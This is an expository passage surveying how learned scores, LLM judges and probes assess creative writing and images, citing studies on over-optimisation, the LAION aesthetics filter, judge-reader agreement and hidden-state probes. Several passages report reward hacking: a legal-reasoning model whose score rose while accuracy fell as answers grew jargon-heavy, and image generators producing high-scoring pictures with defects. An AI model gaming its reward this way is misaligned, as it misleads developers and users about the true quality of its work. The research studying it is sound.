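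The examples that models imitate can themselves be repetitive. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that two researchers traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time, and attributed this to instruction tuning. The narrowing isn't universal, though, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs were more varied than the text they were meant to match.

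Much of the variety also seems to survive training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, their creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found that preference training, which can make a model's own writing more predictable, barely changed how much models favoured the more predictable of two stories when asked which was better. Each model judged pairs of stories from the other model family. The estimated increase in this preference was under one percentage point, though with only ten writing prompts the true figure could be a few points higher. After training, length and the order in which the stories appeared had more influence on the models' choices.

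Asking which story was "more creative" gave much worse results. Both base models reliably chose a story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained models did, and one picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. The models were small, and they were LLM judges rather than reward models. Conventional taste explains little of the failure, since a judge that favored clichés would have had no reason to prefer scrambled ones.

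### When the score rises and quality falls

A score can predict people's choices well on ordinary drafts and still mislead a program that searches for the highest score. Suppose each score is the draft's true quality plus a random error, and both vary by the same amount. A draft that scores 2 points above average will then be only about 1 point better than average, because the search favors errors that raise the score as well as true quality. Choosing by score still helps in this case, but quality improves less than the score does. True quality would fall as the search found higher scores only if something else were also happening, such as errors growing as the drafts became less like the ones people compared.

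The standard measurement of this problem, which researchers call over-optimisation, comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a large reward model, whose "gold" scores defined true quality. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, then selected outputs that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a model to produce them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

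For best-of-n selection, the gold score closely followed *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). For instance, if *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 drafts and fall with more. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

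Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Raising the penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't give better quality for the same amount of change.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much a developer can gain by buying more comparisons. They derived a limit on the gain that is roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of log *M* and *K* sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons should permit only a small divergence. Because of the logarithm, additional comparisons bring diminishing gains. If the gain followed √log *M* exactly, going from 600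 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the best quality reached rose about as slowly as the formula predicts. A formula without the square root fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in two of the noisier tests, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues have tested their laws on human preferences. Human readers might be harder to satisfy than a fixed network, because they can tire of a trick.

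Other curves are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount does no harm, since it still ranks them correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that the search finds.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows what such errors can look like in law. It describes a model trained on a flawed score for legal reasoning. Between the 15th and 45th steps of training, the average score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The problem could be detected because the legal questions had right answers. If a model learned a similar habit in fiction, such as ending stories with a solemn line about silence, only readers could tell the developer that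 it had gone stale.

Developers can collect fresh judgements on the new outputs and retrain the reward model. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests than those that don't, but often do worse when developers use the scores to train a model.

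### A filter for beautiful pictures

Developers have already used learned scores of beauty to help choose the pictures that image generators are trained on. The best-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, made by the founder of LAION, a non-profit that assembles open datasets. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined the predictor's scores and origins in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

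The predictor is a small network that takes its input from CLIP, a larger network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers. It learned from ratings from 1 to 10 rather than from pairs, and it estimates how much people would like a picture. LAION used it to filter a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures that passed this filter. Taylor and colleagues note that companies now say much less about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much current generators depend on the predictor.

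The ratings came from three groups of people:

| Source | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photography contest website | 255,530 | Its members, from 2002 to 2012 | 210 |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Pictures of logos | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87% of the ratings in their group. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the network's design by looking at the results, and weighted the three sources by what he called his "subjective taste". Unlike the other raters, the contest members judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, and pictures on grim themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A network trained on the raw numbers may therefore have learned to score cheerful pictures higher.

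Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Pablo Picasso and none of 479 by Salvador Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Impressionism, the kind of painting that the Salon juries turned away, scored well, with a median of 5.89 against 5.87 for Realism, but the movements that came afterwards scored much lower. One would expect this pattern from a predictor that learns a settled taste and does not change afterwards.

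Among 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, nearly all of them paintings, prints and photographs by Western or Japanese artists. No work from the museum's African, Oceanian and ancient American collection reached 6. Part of the reason may be that the predictor gives higher scores to flat pictures than to photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, even though it belongs to the Western canon.

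In the contest website's data, photographs that divided the voters tended to be unconventional, for instance in their technique. The dataset kept the full spread of votes, but the predictor learned only from the average, so it treated a photograph that half the voters loved and half hated like one that everybody found ordinary.

The audit shows which pictures the predictor rates highly, but not how often today's viewers would disagree with its ratings, since Taylor and colleagues didn't ask any. Research on newer image scores suggests how such scores can fail. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained image generators on several scores meant to capture beauty or human preference, and across these scores the generators learned to make high-scoring pictures with visible defects. Combining scores only partly solved the problem. Adding a small model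 trained to penalise such defects made the pictures more realistic. The failure is common enough that *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as scores that rise while people judge the pictures to be worse. A score that matches viewers' judgments of ordinary pictures may therefore fail to match their judgments of pictures made to score highly.

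### Buying the judgement of experts

One response to hasty or narrow ratings is to hire better judges. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes how a market for such judgements had grown by 2026. Surge, a company that supplies training data to the leading AI laboratories, has poets and other published writers compare pairs of machine-written texts and comment on them. Contra, a hiring platform for creative workers, opened a division that sells its members' judgements to AI developers. Its chief executive, Ben Huffman, says people at the top of their fields can earn about $50 to $250 an hour. A start-up called Taste Labs raised $18.5 million to collect expert judgements, starting with design.

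Some companies that make creative software collect human judgments themselves. The design company Figma asks its designers for examples of "great" and "good" work, because its head of AI research finds that general-purpose models often can't judge design reliably. Krea, which makes image and video tools, gets feedback from the architecture firm Henning Larsen on how accurate and useful its pictures are.

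This is close to what Hume recommended, but somebody still has to choose the critics. Nick Heiner of Surge tells Fast Company that a company can have one set of experts review another and demote the poor reviewers. It can also change the instructions or give some people's choices more weight. He concludes that the result depends on the taste of both the experts and the people running the project. The poetry prize had the same weakness, since whoever appoints the jury strongly influences who wins.

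People in the business disagree about whether preference data can give models taste. Edwin Chen, who founded Surge, expects models with taste "very soon", because one supposedly human ability after another has turned out to be a pattern that models can learn. Huffman thinks preference data improve a model's output but will never enable the model to make something truly new and tasteful. Both men sell expert judgements, so Chen has a reason to promise that those judgements will produce taste, and Huffman has a reason to say experts will always be needed. The article reports no test of whether paying poets makes the models' poems better.

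Expertise doesn't remove disagreement, either. If half the poets prefer spare verse nine times in ten and the other half prefer ornate verse nine times in ten, the two styles still get equal learned scores.

### A score for each reader

The direct way to handle opposed tastes is to learn a separate score for each reader. In the earlier example, a model given each reader's group would learn a gap of 2.2 for one group and −2.2 for the other, instead of zero, and would predict nine choices out of ten correctly instead of five.

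An individual's preferences are hard to learn because each person provides little data. If a reader picks the sparer story in eight pairs out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for how often she would do so in the long run is about 49% to 94%. Developers can reduce this problem by learning a few common scores from everyone's choices, perhaps one that rewards spare prose and one that rewards suspense, and using each reader's choices only to decide how to mix them. This works as long as the reader's taste is a mixture of tastes that other people have.

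Another approach is to describe a person's habits of judgement in words. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats differences between raters as information instead of error, and uses a language model to write a profile of each rater. According to one profile, a rater deciding whether two questions meant the same thing relied mainly on similar wording. The same kind of profile could record that a reader forgives a weak plot but never a weak ending, although judging literature is very different from judging paraphrases.

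A system can also ask people what they like, but it may learn to ask badly. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) examined a model trained by reinforcement learning to question users before helping them with a medical problem. The model asked eight simulated users the same three questions in the same order, although the users had quite different preferences and included a violin maker, an engineer and an artist. Training had produced a fixed sequence that worked fairly well on average, whereas a personal score is supposed to account for differences between users.

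## Do model verdicts on stories match readers' verdicts?

A learned score or an LLM judge is useful to a writer only if its verdicts resemble readers' verdicts. Researchers test this by having people and models judge the same texts. How good a model's rate of agreement with readers is depends on how often readers agree with one another.

### How far readers agree

Two readers can agree about most stories without sharing any taste. Suppose each of them approves 90% of stories at random. They will both approve 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of coincidence:

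κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for these two readers and 1 for readers who always agree.

In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), people and an LLM judge decided whether a prediction of a story's ending matched the real ending, which takes less taste than rating the story. Pairs of people agreed on 70.5% of verdicts, where chance would have given about 51%, so their kappa was 0.395. The judge's average kappa with individual people was 0.257. On short stories, kappa was 0.457 between people but only 0.289 between the judge and people, so the judge missed something that people could see. On long stories, kappa between people fell to 0.272 while the judge's kappa with people was 0.378, so a low kappa there reflects the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the judge.

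Experts can agree well about a whole story even if they often disagree about parts of it. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with experienced writers to devise the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. It has 14 yes-or-no questions, grouped under four headings from psychologist E. Paul Torrance's older creativity test: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. One question is whether the ending feels natural and earned, and another is whether the story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. The researchers chose 12 *New Yorker* stories and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten experts gave more than 2,000 answers about the resulting 48 stories, or roughly three answers per question for each story.

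According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), the experts' agreement was moderate on single questions and strong overall. Adding up answers can have this effect because errors partly cancel. Suppose two experts' answers to any one question correlate at 0.4, all 14 questions measure the same quality, and the experts' errors are independent. Their totals will then correlate at (14 × 0.4) / (1 + 13 × 0.4), or about 0.9. The choice of stories probably helped too, since it may not take much expertise to tell a *New Yorker* story from one by a 2023 model. Even so, none of the models Chakrabarty and colleagues tried as judges, which are now several generations old, gave verdicts that correlated positively with the experts'.

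Combining people's verdicts can also make a judge look better. It cancels some of each person's quirks, so a judge can match the combined verdict more often than two people match each other. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) checked its LLM judge against the researchers' own annotations of 100 samples. The researchers agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with their combined verdict 89.9% of the time. The judge did slightly worse than a person on measures of quality and slightly better on measures of diversity, where the researchers disagreed more.

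A combined verdict may also match the views of few of the people whose votes went into it. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study that ranked language models separately for each of 115 people who had voted on a public website. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry formula, but 0.43 using Elo, a rating system from chess. The correlation depends so much on the method that it can't show how much the voters' tastes differed. Most people probably cast too few votes for a reliable personal ranking.

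### Pairs without obvious mistakes

A judge can do well on many tests just by spotting errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage with WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in eight genres: fiction, poetry, scripts, role-playing, humour, non-fiction, promotional writing and functional documents such as product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded those with serious errors.

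Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the texts from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and publishable). The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different. They then tested 21 model judges, mostly from 2025.

| Kind of judge | Models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result in either language |
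|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only output a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
| Reward models that reason before scoring | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that reasons before judging, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues give the English score as the accuracy of such models as a group, and conclude that judging taste may require reasoning. But another reasoning reward model of the same size scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese, so something else about the best model, such as its training data, must also matter. Reasoning didn't help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, below the 68.7% of ByteDance's non-reasoning model, Doubao-1.5-Pro.

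*RMGAP* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. A reward model that only outputs a score chose correctly in 67.7% of writing pairs, slightly more than on reasoning tasks. A model that writes out its verdict was correct 65.7% of the time on reasoning and 62.4% on writing. *RMGAP* suggests that superficial differences in format and phrasing may distract such models when texts are long.

The judges tested on WritingPreferenceBench differed more than the averages suggest. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65.7% in English is well above chance, as is the 62.6% of the best reward model that only outputs a score. Reward models of that type averaged 52.7%, but this figure is uncertain because two of the other models in this group have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

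Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varied by genre. In English, the best reward model's accuracy ranged from 65.5% on role-playing to 92.0% on poetry, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.8% on scripts to 80.0% on poetry. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the percentages imply only about 25 pairs of English poems and 23 of English scripts. A judge that guessed on 25 pairs could easily score anything from 32% to 68%.

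The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges picked the annotators' favourite less than half the time, and three of them picked it in only 4 of 23 pairs (17.4%). A judge guessing at random would do that badly only about once in 770 tries. These three judges could tell the scripts apart, but they seem to have picked scripts for something that the annotators disliked.

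The annotators' verdicts also have weaknesses. The researchers matched lengths only loosely, and the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words against 840 for the rejected ones, so a judge biased toward longer texts might have scored higher as a result. The study also doesn't report how often the annotators agreed, so the accuracy a perfect judge could reach is unknown. Requiring two of three annotators to agree excludes few pairs, because at least two will always agree unless someone scores the texts equally. The required gap in scores probably removed more of the doubtful pairs.

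Newer judges have not clearly done better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on 526 of these pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 picked the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time and GLM-5.1 59.1%. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, scored 63.9% when it reasoned first and 61.6% when it didn't, so being better at most tasks evidently doesn't make a model better at predicting these annotators' taste. Giving the models a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% but hardly helped the others.

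### Learning what a forum likes

LLM judges did much better on stories that people had written. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The test used 2,480 pairs of stories posted since 2023. In each pair, the preferred story had been posted later and had less time to collect votes, but still led by at least a quarter of its own votes. At first, the longer story won about 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

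Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the story with more votes in 73% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 in 71% and o4-mini in 70%. The researchers also trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of older stories from the forum. The best, based on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, reached 78%. Reasoning made the trained judges worse here. A judge trained on examples from GPT-4.1 to write out its reasons was right in 72% of pairs, while the best judge that gave only a verdict did almost as well as the Llama model.

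On the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.3% and o4-mini 56.6%. The forum's writers probably differed more in skill than a set of language models does, and each verdict combined the votes of many readers instead of a few annotators. Both differences would make the better story easier to identify in the forum's pairs. Errors don't seem to explain much of the gap, though. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs closely, the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while the losers felt dry but didn't typically have bad grammar.

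The network learned from the forum's record to predict 78% of its later verdicts, though it had never voted or argued there. This is good evidence that an outsider can learn what a group will value. The trained model was much less accurate at predicting which AI-written stories other readers would prefer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model picked the best and worst for each prompt. The 46 crowd-workers, from the United States and Britain, preferred the model's "best" story only 56.4% of the time.

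That is a weak result even if readers' tastes differ widely. In the simple model of shared taste, a perfect judge agrees with an individual on 67% of random pairs when only a quarter of taste is shared, and it should do better when comparing the best story with the worst. The trained model did no better on other collections of writing. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% on five of them, and was 47% on 144 pairs based on *Art or Artifice?*, which is no better than guessing. It seems to have learned mostly what readers of that forum like in one another's stories. A publisher would have to retrain the model on the verdicts of its target readers.

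### When every story gets full marks

The judges in these tests chose between two texts. Judges that rate one text at a time can fail in another way, by giving nearly everything the highest mark. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had 115 people and an LLM judge rate 200 short stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024. Members of r/WritingPrompts wrote 100 of the stories, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written which story.

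The last column of the table compares the judge's ranking of the human stories with the readers', using Kendall's tau-b. This coefficient is 1 if both put every pair of stories in the same order, −1 if they always put them in opposite orders, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. It corrects for ties. Without ties, a value of 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers put about 62% of pairs in the same order.

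| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories | Tau-b, human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |

Readers found the human and machine stories about equally creative, and the small difference in the averages could easily be due to chance. The model judge gave every machine story 5 for creativity, so its scores couldn't be used to pick the best one, although readers' ratings of these stories varied. On the human stories, its scores agreed a little with readers' ratings of creativity and not at all with their ratings of surprise.

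A correlation as low as 0.23 may reflect noise in the readers' ratings rather than a poor judge. Each story had only about 2.2 ratings on average, so one unusual reader could change its rank a lot. If shared taste accounted for a quarter of the variation in readers' ratings, even a perfect judge of that taste would reach a tau of only about 0.45 against averages of so few ratings.

The judge's ratings were also saturated, with nearly all of them at the top of the scale. Suppose it gave 90 of the 100 human stories a 5 for creativity and the other ten a 4, which would produce its average of 4.90. It would have distinguished only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Even if the ten were the stories readers liked least, its tau-b could not have exceeded about 0.43, assuming no ties in the readers' ratings. Noise would lower this limit further, so 0.23 for creativity may be less poor than it looks.

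The judge's ratings for surprise had almost no correlation with readers' ratings. Saturation should have mattered less here, because the judge's surprise ratings were less crowded at the top than its creativity ratings. Readers may have agreed less with each other about surprise, but the study doesn't report how much they agreed on any rating. Random differences between readers can't easily explain the judge's preference for machine stories, because they mostly average out over 100 stories.

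Translation may also explain why readers didn't share this preference. About 91% of them were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian was comparing machine-written stories with human stories that a machine had reworded. This could have hidden a difference in style.

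Tutone and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try a stronger judge, and they say that models such as GPT-5 or Claude 4 might show the bias to a different degree. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about Llama 3.3 than about LLM judges in general. The results for GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1 on WritingPreferenceBench suggest that a newer model wouldn't necessarily agree with readers, but those judges compared pairs instead of giving scores that could bunch at the end of a scale.

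Readers' ratings of creativity correlated with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise and value. Llama 3.3's ratings of creativity correlated most strongly with its ratings of elaboration, which depends on how much detail a story contains. They did not correlate with its ratings of surprise, although surprise is part of Boden's definition of creativity.

Simple formulas did no better than the judge. One of them, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text's wording doesn't occur in a very large collection of web pages. Its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07. Readers also gave slightly lower ratings to stories that a language model predicted poorly, so rarity is evidently no better than frequency as a guide to what readers value.

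### The preference for machine-written text

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference for machine stories a self-preference bias, but the judge, Llama 3.3, hadn't written any of the stories. It may have favoured a polished style that many language models share.

Only some other judges share this preference. Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two human annotators on 100 short literary texts that Persian speakers had posted online and 100 that GPT-3.5 had written on the same themes, such as love and longing. The human texts came from a collection averaging about 26 words per text, and GPT-3.5 wrote single sentences. GPT-4o tended to score the machine texts higher than the human ones, which was one of the researchers' reasons for choosing Claude as their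 judge.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reflects how close the ratings are as well as their order. If one rater gives three texts 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but a version of the intraclass correlation that penalises differences in level would be about 0.33.

The two annotators' agreement with each other ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, depending on the quality they were rating and who had written the texts. Claude's agreement with their average rating ranged from 0.39 to 0.69. The annotators agreed least on the fluency of human texts, at 0.42. Claude's agreement with their average there was 0.39, nearly as high, while GPT-4o, another general-purpose model of the same period, scored −0.26, so its ratings tended to be the opposite of theirs. The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because an average of two ratings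 is less noisy than either alone. Judging a sentence is also easier than judging a story.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found an LLM judge that scored human writing higher than machine writing. They compared 150 human narratives with 150 by language models, and also used human-written film summaries. The judge rated background, logic, development and originality from 1 to 5, averaging 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the machine plots. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human plot would score higher than a randomly chosen machine plot about 76% of the time.

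The researchers had labelled the human plots creative and the machine plots uncreative, because an earlier study had found less variety and worse pacing in the machine plots. Six graduate students checked a sample of pairs from this and two other collections, and agreed with the labels 73% of the time. The judge matched the labels on these plots about as often as the students did across the three collections.

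The judge may be less successful in other uses, because Lu and colleagues reported the best of many settings and the judge may have read about the films during its training. LLM judges' verdicts also shifted with small changes to the instructions, and when the same judge evaluated the same text three times, its verdicts were consistent in only 40% of cases. An inconsistent judge can still separate two large groups on average, but it is little help to a writer choosing between two drafts.

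The judges' preferences might depend on the skill of the human writers. Llama 3.3 compared machine stories with those of amateurs on a forum, whereas the judge in Lu and colleagues' study compared machine plots with experts' work. If both judges reward polish and development, the first would favour machines and the second would favour people. But the studies also used different criteria and kinds of text. Giving both sets of texts to one judge, with the same instructions, would help to show whether the writers' skill made the difference.

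## Judgements that are hard to put into words

Llama 3.3 gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, but its internal calculations may still have differed between the stories. A network can represent a difference in quality, meaning that the numbers inside it vary consistently between better and worse texts. It can also act on the difference, for instance by writing something else, or identify the better text when asked. A network may have one of these abilities without the others, and so may a person. A baker who adds flour because the dough feels wrong may be unable to tell an apprentice what she felt. A wrong verdict from an LLM judge shows only that it failed to identify the better text when asked. It may still represent the difference or act on it.

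### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. Thomas used a probe to separate profound sentences from pseudo-profound ones.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) built probes that compare two texts. They gave a model both texts and a sentence such as "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent story is Choice 1", and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then repeated this with "Choice 2" as the ending. Subtracting one state from the other cancels most of what the two versions share, such as the subject matter of the stories. They also subtracted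 the average state for each ending to remove the effect of the words "1" and "2". The remainder should mostly reflect which ending fits the model's assessment.

The probe is a logistic regression, the method Oleinik started from, but its inputs are features computed by a large network. Suppose there were only two features, with values of 0.8 and 0.1 and weights of 2 and −1. The weighted total would be 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into an 82% probability that the first story is better. Training adjusts the weights to fit people's choices.

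The probe learns from people's choices, so its success may come more from those choices than from the model. Maiya and colleagues therefore also tried probes that used no labels and took the direction in which the differences varied most. Someone still has to decide which end means "better", but that takes very few examples. Across four families of models, these probes agreed with people more than the models' own verdicts did, except in the smallest model. The tests included short stories that people had rated for qualities such as coherence and surprise. Adding people's labels improved the probes, more for text quality than for common-sense reasoning.

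### Probes against judges

*JudgeBreak*, a paper for a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, made the comparison on a larger scale, across 95 evaluation settings that included creative writing, summaries, ten languages and 33 genres. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% pairwise accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or zero-shot GPT-5.4 judge (one shown no examples of people's verdicts).

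The probes' advantage was uneven, as they won in only 43 of the 95 settings. If a single rival had won or tied the other 52, the probes would have needed an average lead of about 18 points in the settings they won to produce that advantage. The widest gap was in creative writing that experts had annotated on 14 dimensions, where the probes reached 96% and the reward models only 11% to 15%. The reward models' scores would have been right 85% to 89% of the time if reversed, so they tracked a difference that mattered to the experts, but in the wrong direction.

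That difference may not have been subtle. The 14 dimensions suggest the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which *Art or Artifice?* applied to *New Yorker* stories and stories by 2023 models. If those were the texts, a probe could score very well by distinguishing professional prose from machine prose, and a reward model that favoured the polish of machine prose would score very badly.

The comparison also favours the probes. *JudgeBreak* chose each probe's layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a classifier to some of the labelled examples and tests it on the rest. This implies that the probes learned from labels in each setting, while the zero-shot judge had none. Choosing the layer well added 8 points on average, about as much as the probes' lead over the judge. When the researchers tuned GPT-5.4's instructions with a program called DSPy, it narrowed the gap on some tasks but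 still trailed on the hardest creative ones. Labels had also helped on Reddit stories, where the best reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on readers' votes did better than any untrained judge.

*JudgeBreak* therefore shows that people can extract information about quality from Qwen3-32B's hidden states, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it judges or writes. No method, including extraction, did better than 57% on cross-cultural preferences or on creativity criteria from a public voting site, where annotators disagreed.

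### Carrying a difference without using it

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from superficial clues, such as an answer's length. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 LLM judges on LLMBar, a collection of paired answers in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with people's 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. Probes on the same judges reached 84.6%, but always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, and a probe can learn that rule from the labels. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%. Control probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. The judges' internal states therefore held some information about quality that was missing from their verdicts, but much less than the 84.6% suggests.

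Across eight benchmarks, the probes gained most where answer length alone predicted people's choices well. On the two benchmarks where length predicted almost nothing, the probes did slightly worse than the judges' own verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers. They also gave no advantage on two other tasks, in which judges scored one answer at a time against written criteria.

To find out what affects a verdict, the researchers changed hidden states while the judges were running. In the typical judge, copying in states from a different input could flip the verdict starting 58% of the way through the layers, though the verdict itself only became readable at 91%. They also found a direction in the hidden states that carried the judges' bias towards long answers. Removing it eliminated the bias but didn't increase agreement with people. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that the information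 is present and that hidden states influence verdicts, but leave open whether a judge uses this particular information.

For some purposes, a developer can use a probe to extract a judgement that the judge can't put into words. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small model on preferences that a probe supplied for LLMBar, and it agreed with people on 78.7% of 80 test pairs. Agreement was 46.3% when the small model was trained on the judge's own verdicts, and 82.5% when it was trained on human labels. A developer could similarly let a probe choose between a novelist's drafts. This would satisfy premise 4 if the probe's choices were good enough, although the judge would then be the model and the probe together.

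### Reasons that don't match the scores

A judge may also respond to one feature of a text but name another as the reason. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, rate passages by well-known authors on a ten-point scale. The reasoning included praise for their vocabulary. Moëll then weakened one feature at a time in five passages and had the model rate them again. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by 0.4 points on average, while simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8 and making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3. The effect of a generic voice ranged widely, from 0.4 points for George Orwell's passage to 5.7 for Virginia Woolf's.

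These are rough figures from five passages, and some of the rewrites may have worsened the passages more than others. The model also identified several of the authors, so their reputations may have raised the scores it gave the original passages. Even so, a list of criteria based on the model's stated reasons would probably give vocabulary too much weight.

### Passing a concept from one model to another

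Ludwig Wittgenstein asked why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee, and whether we lack the words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, turned his question into an experiment on language models. One model, the transmitter, receives a prompt that describes a concept, such as a joke that ends with a surprise, and uses it to label texts "yes" or "no". A second model, the receiver, sees 30 of the labelled texts but not the prompt, and writes a prompt that could have produced the labels. The researchers then apply both prompts to new texts and compare the labels. This is a better test than comparing the wording of the prompts, because a receiver could write a prompt that sounds right but be unable to apply it.

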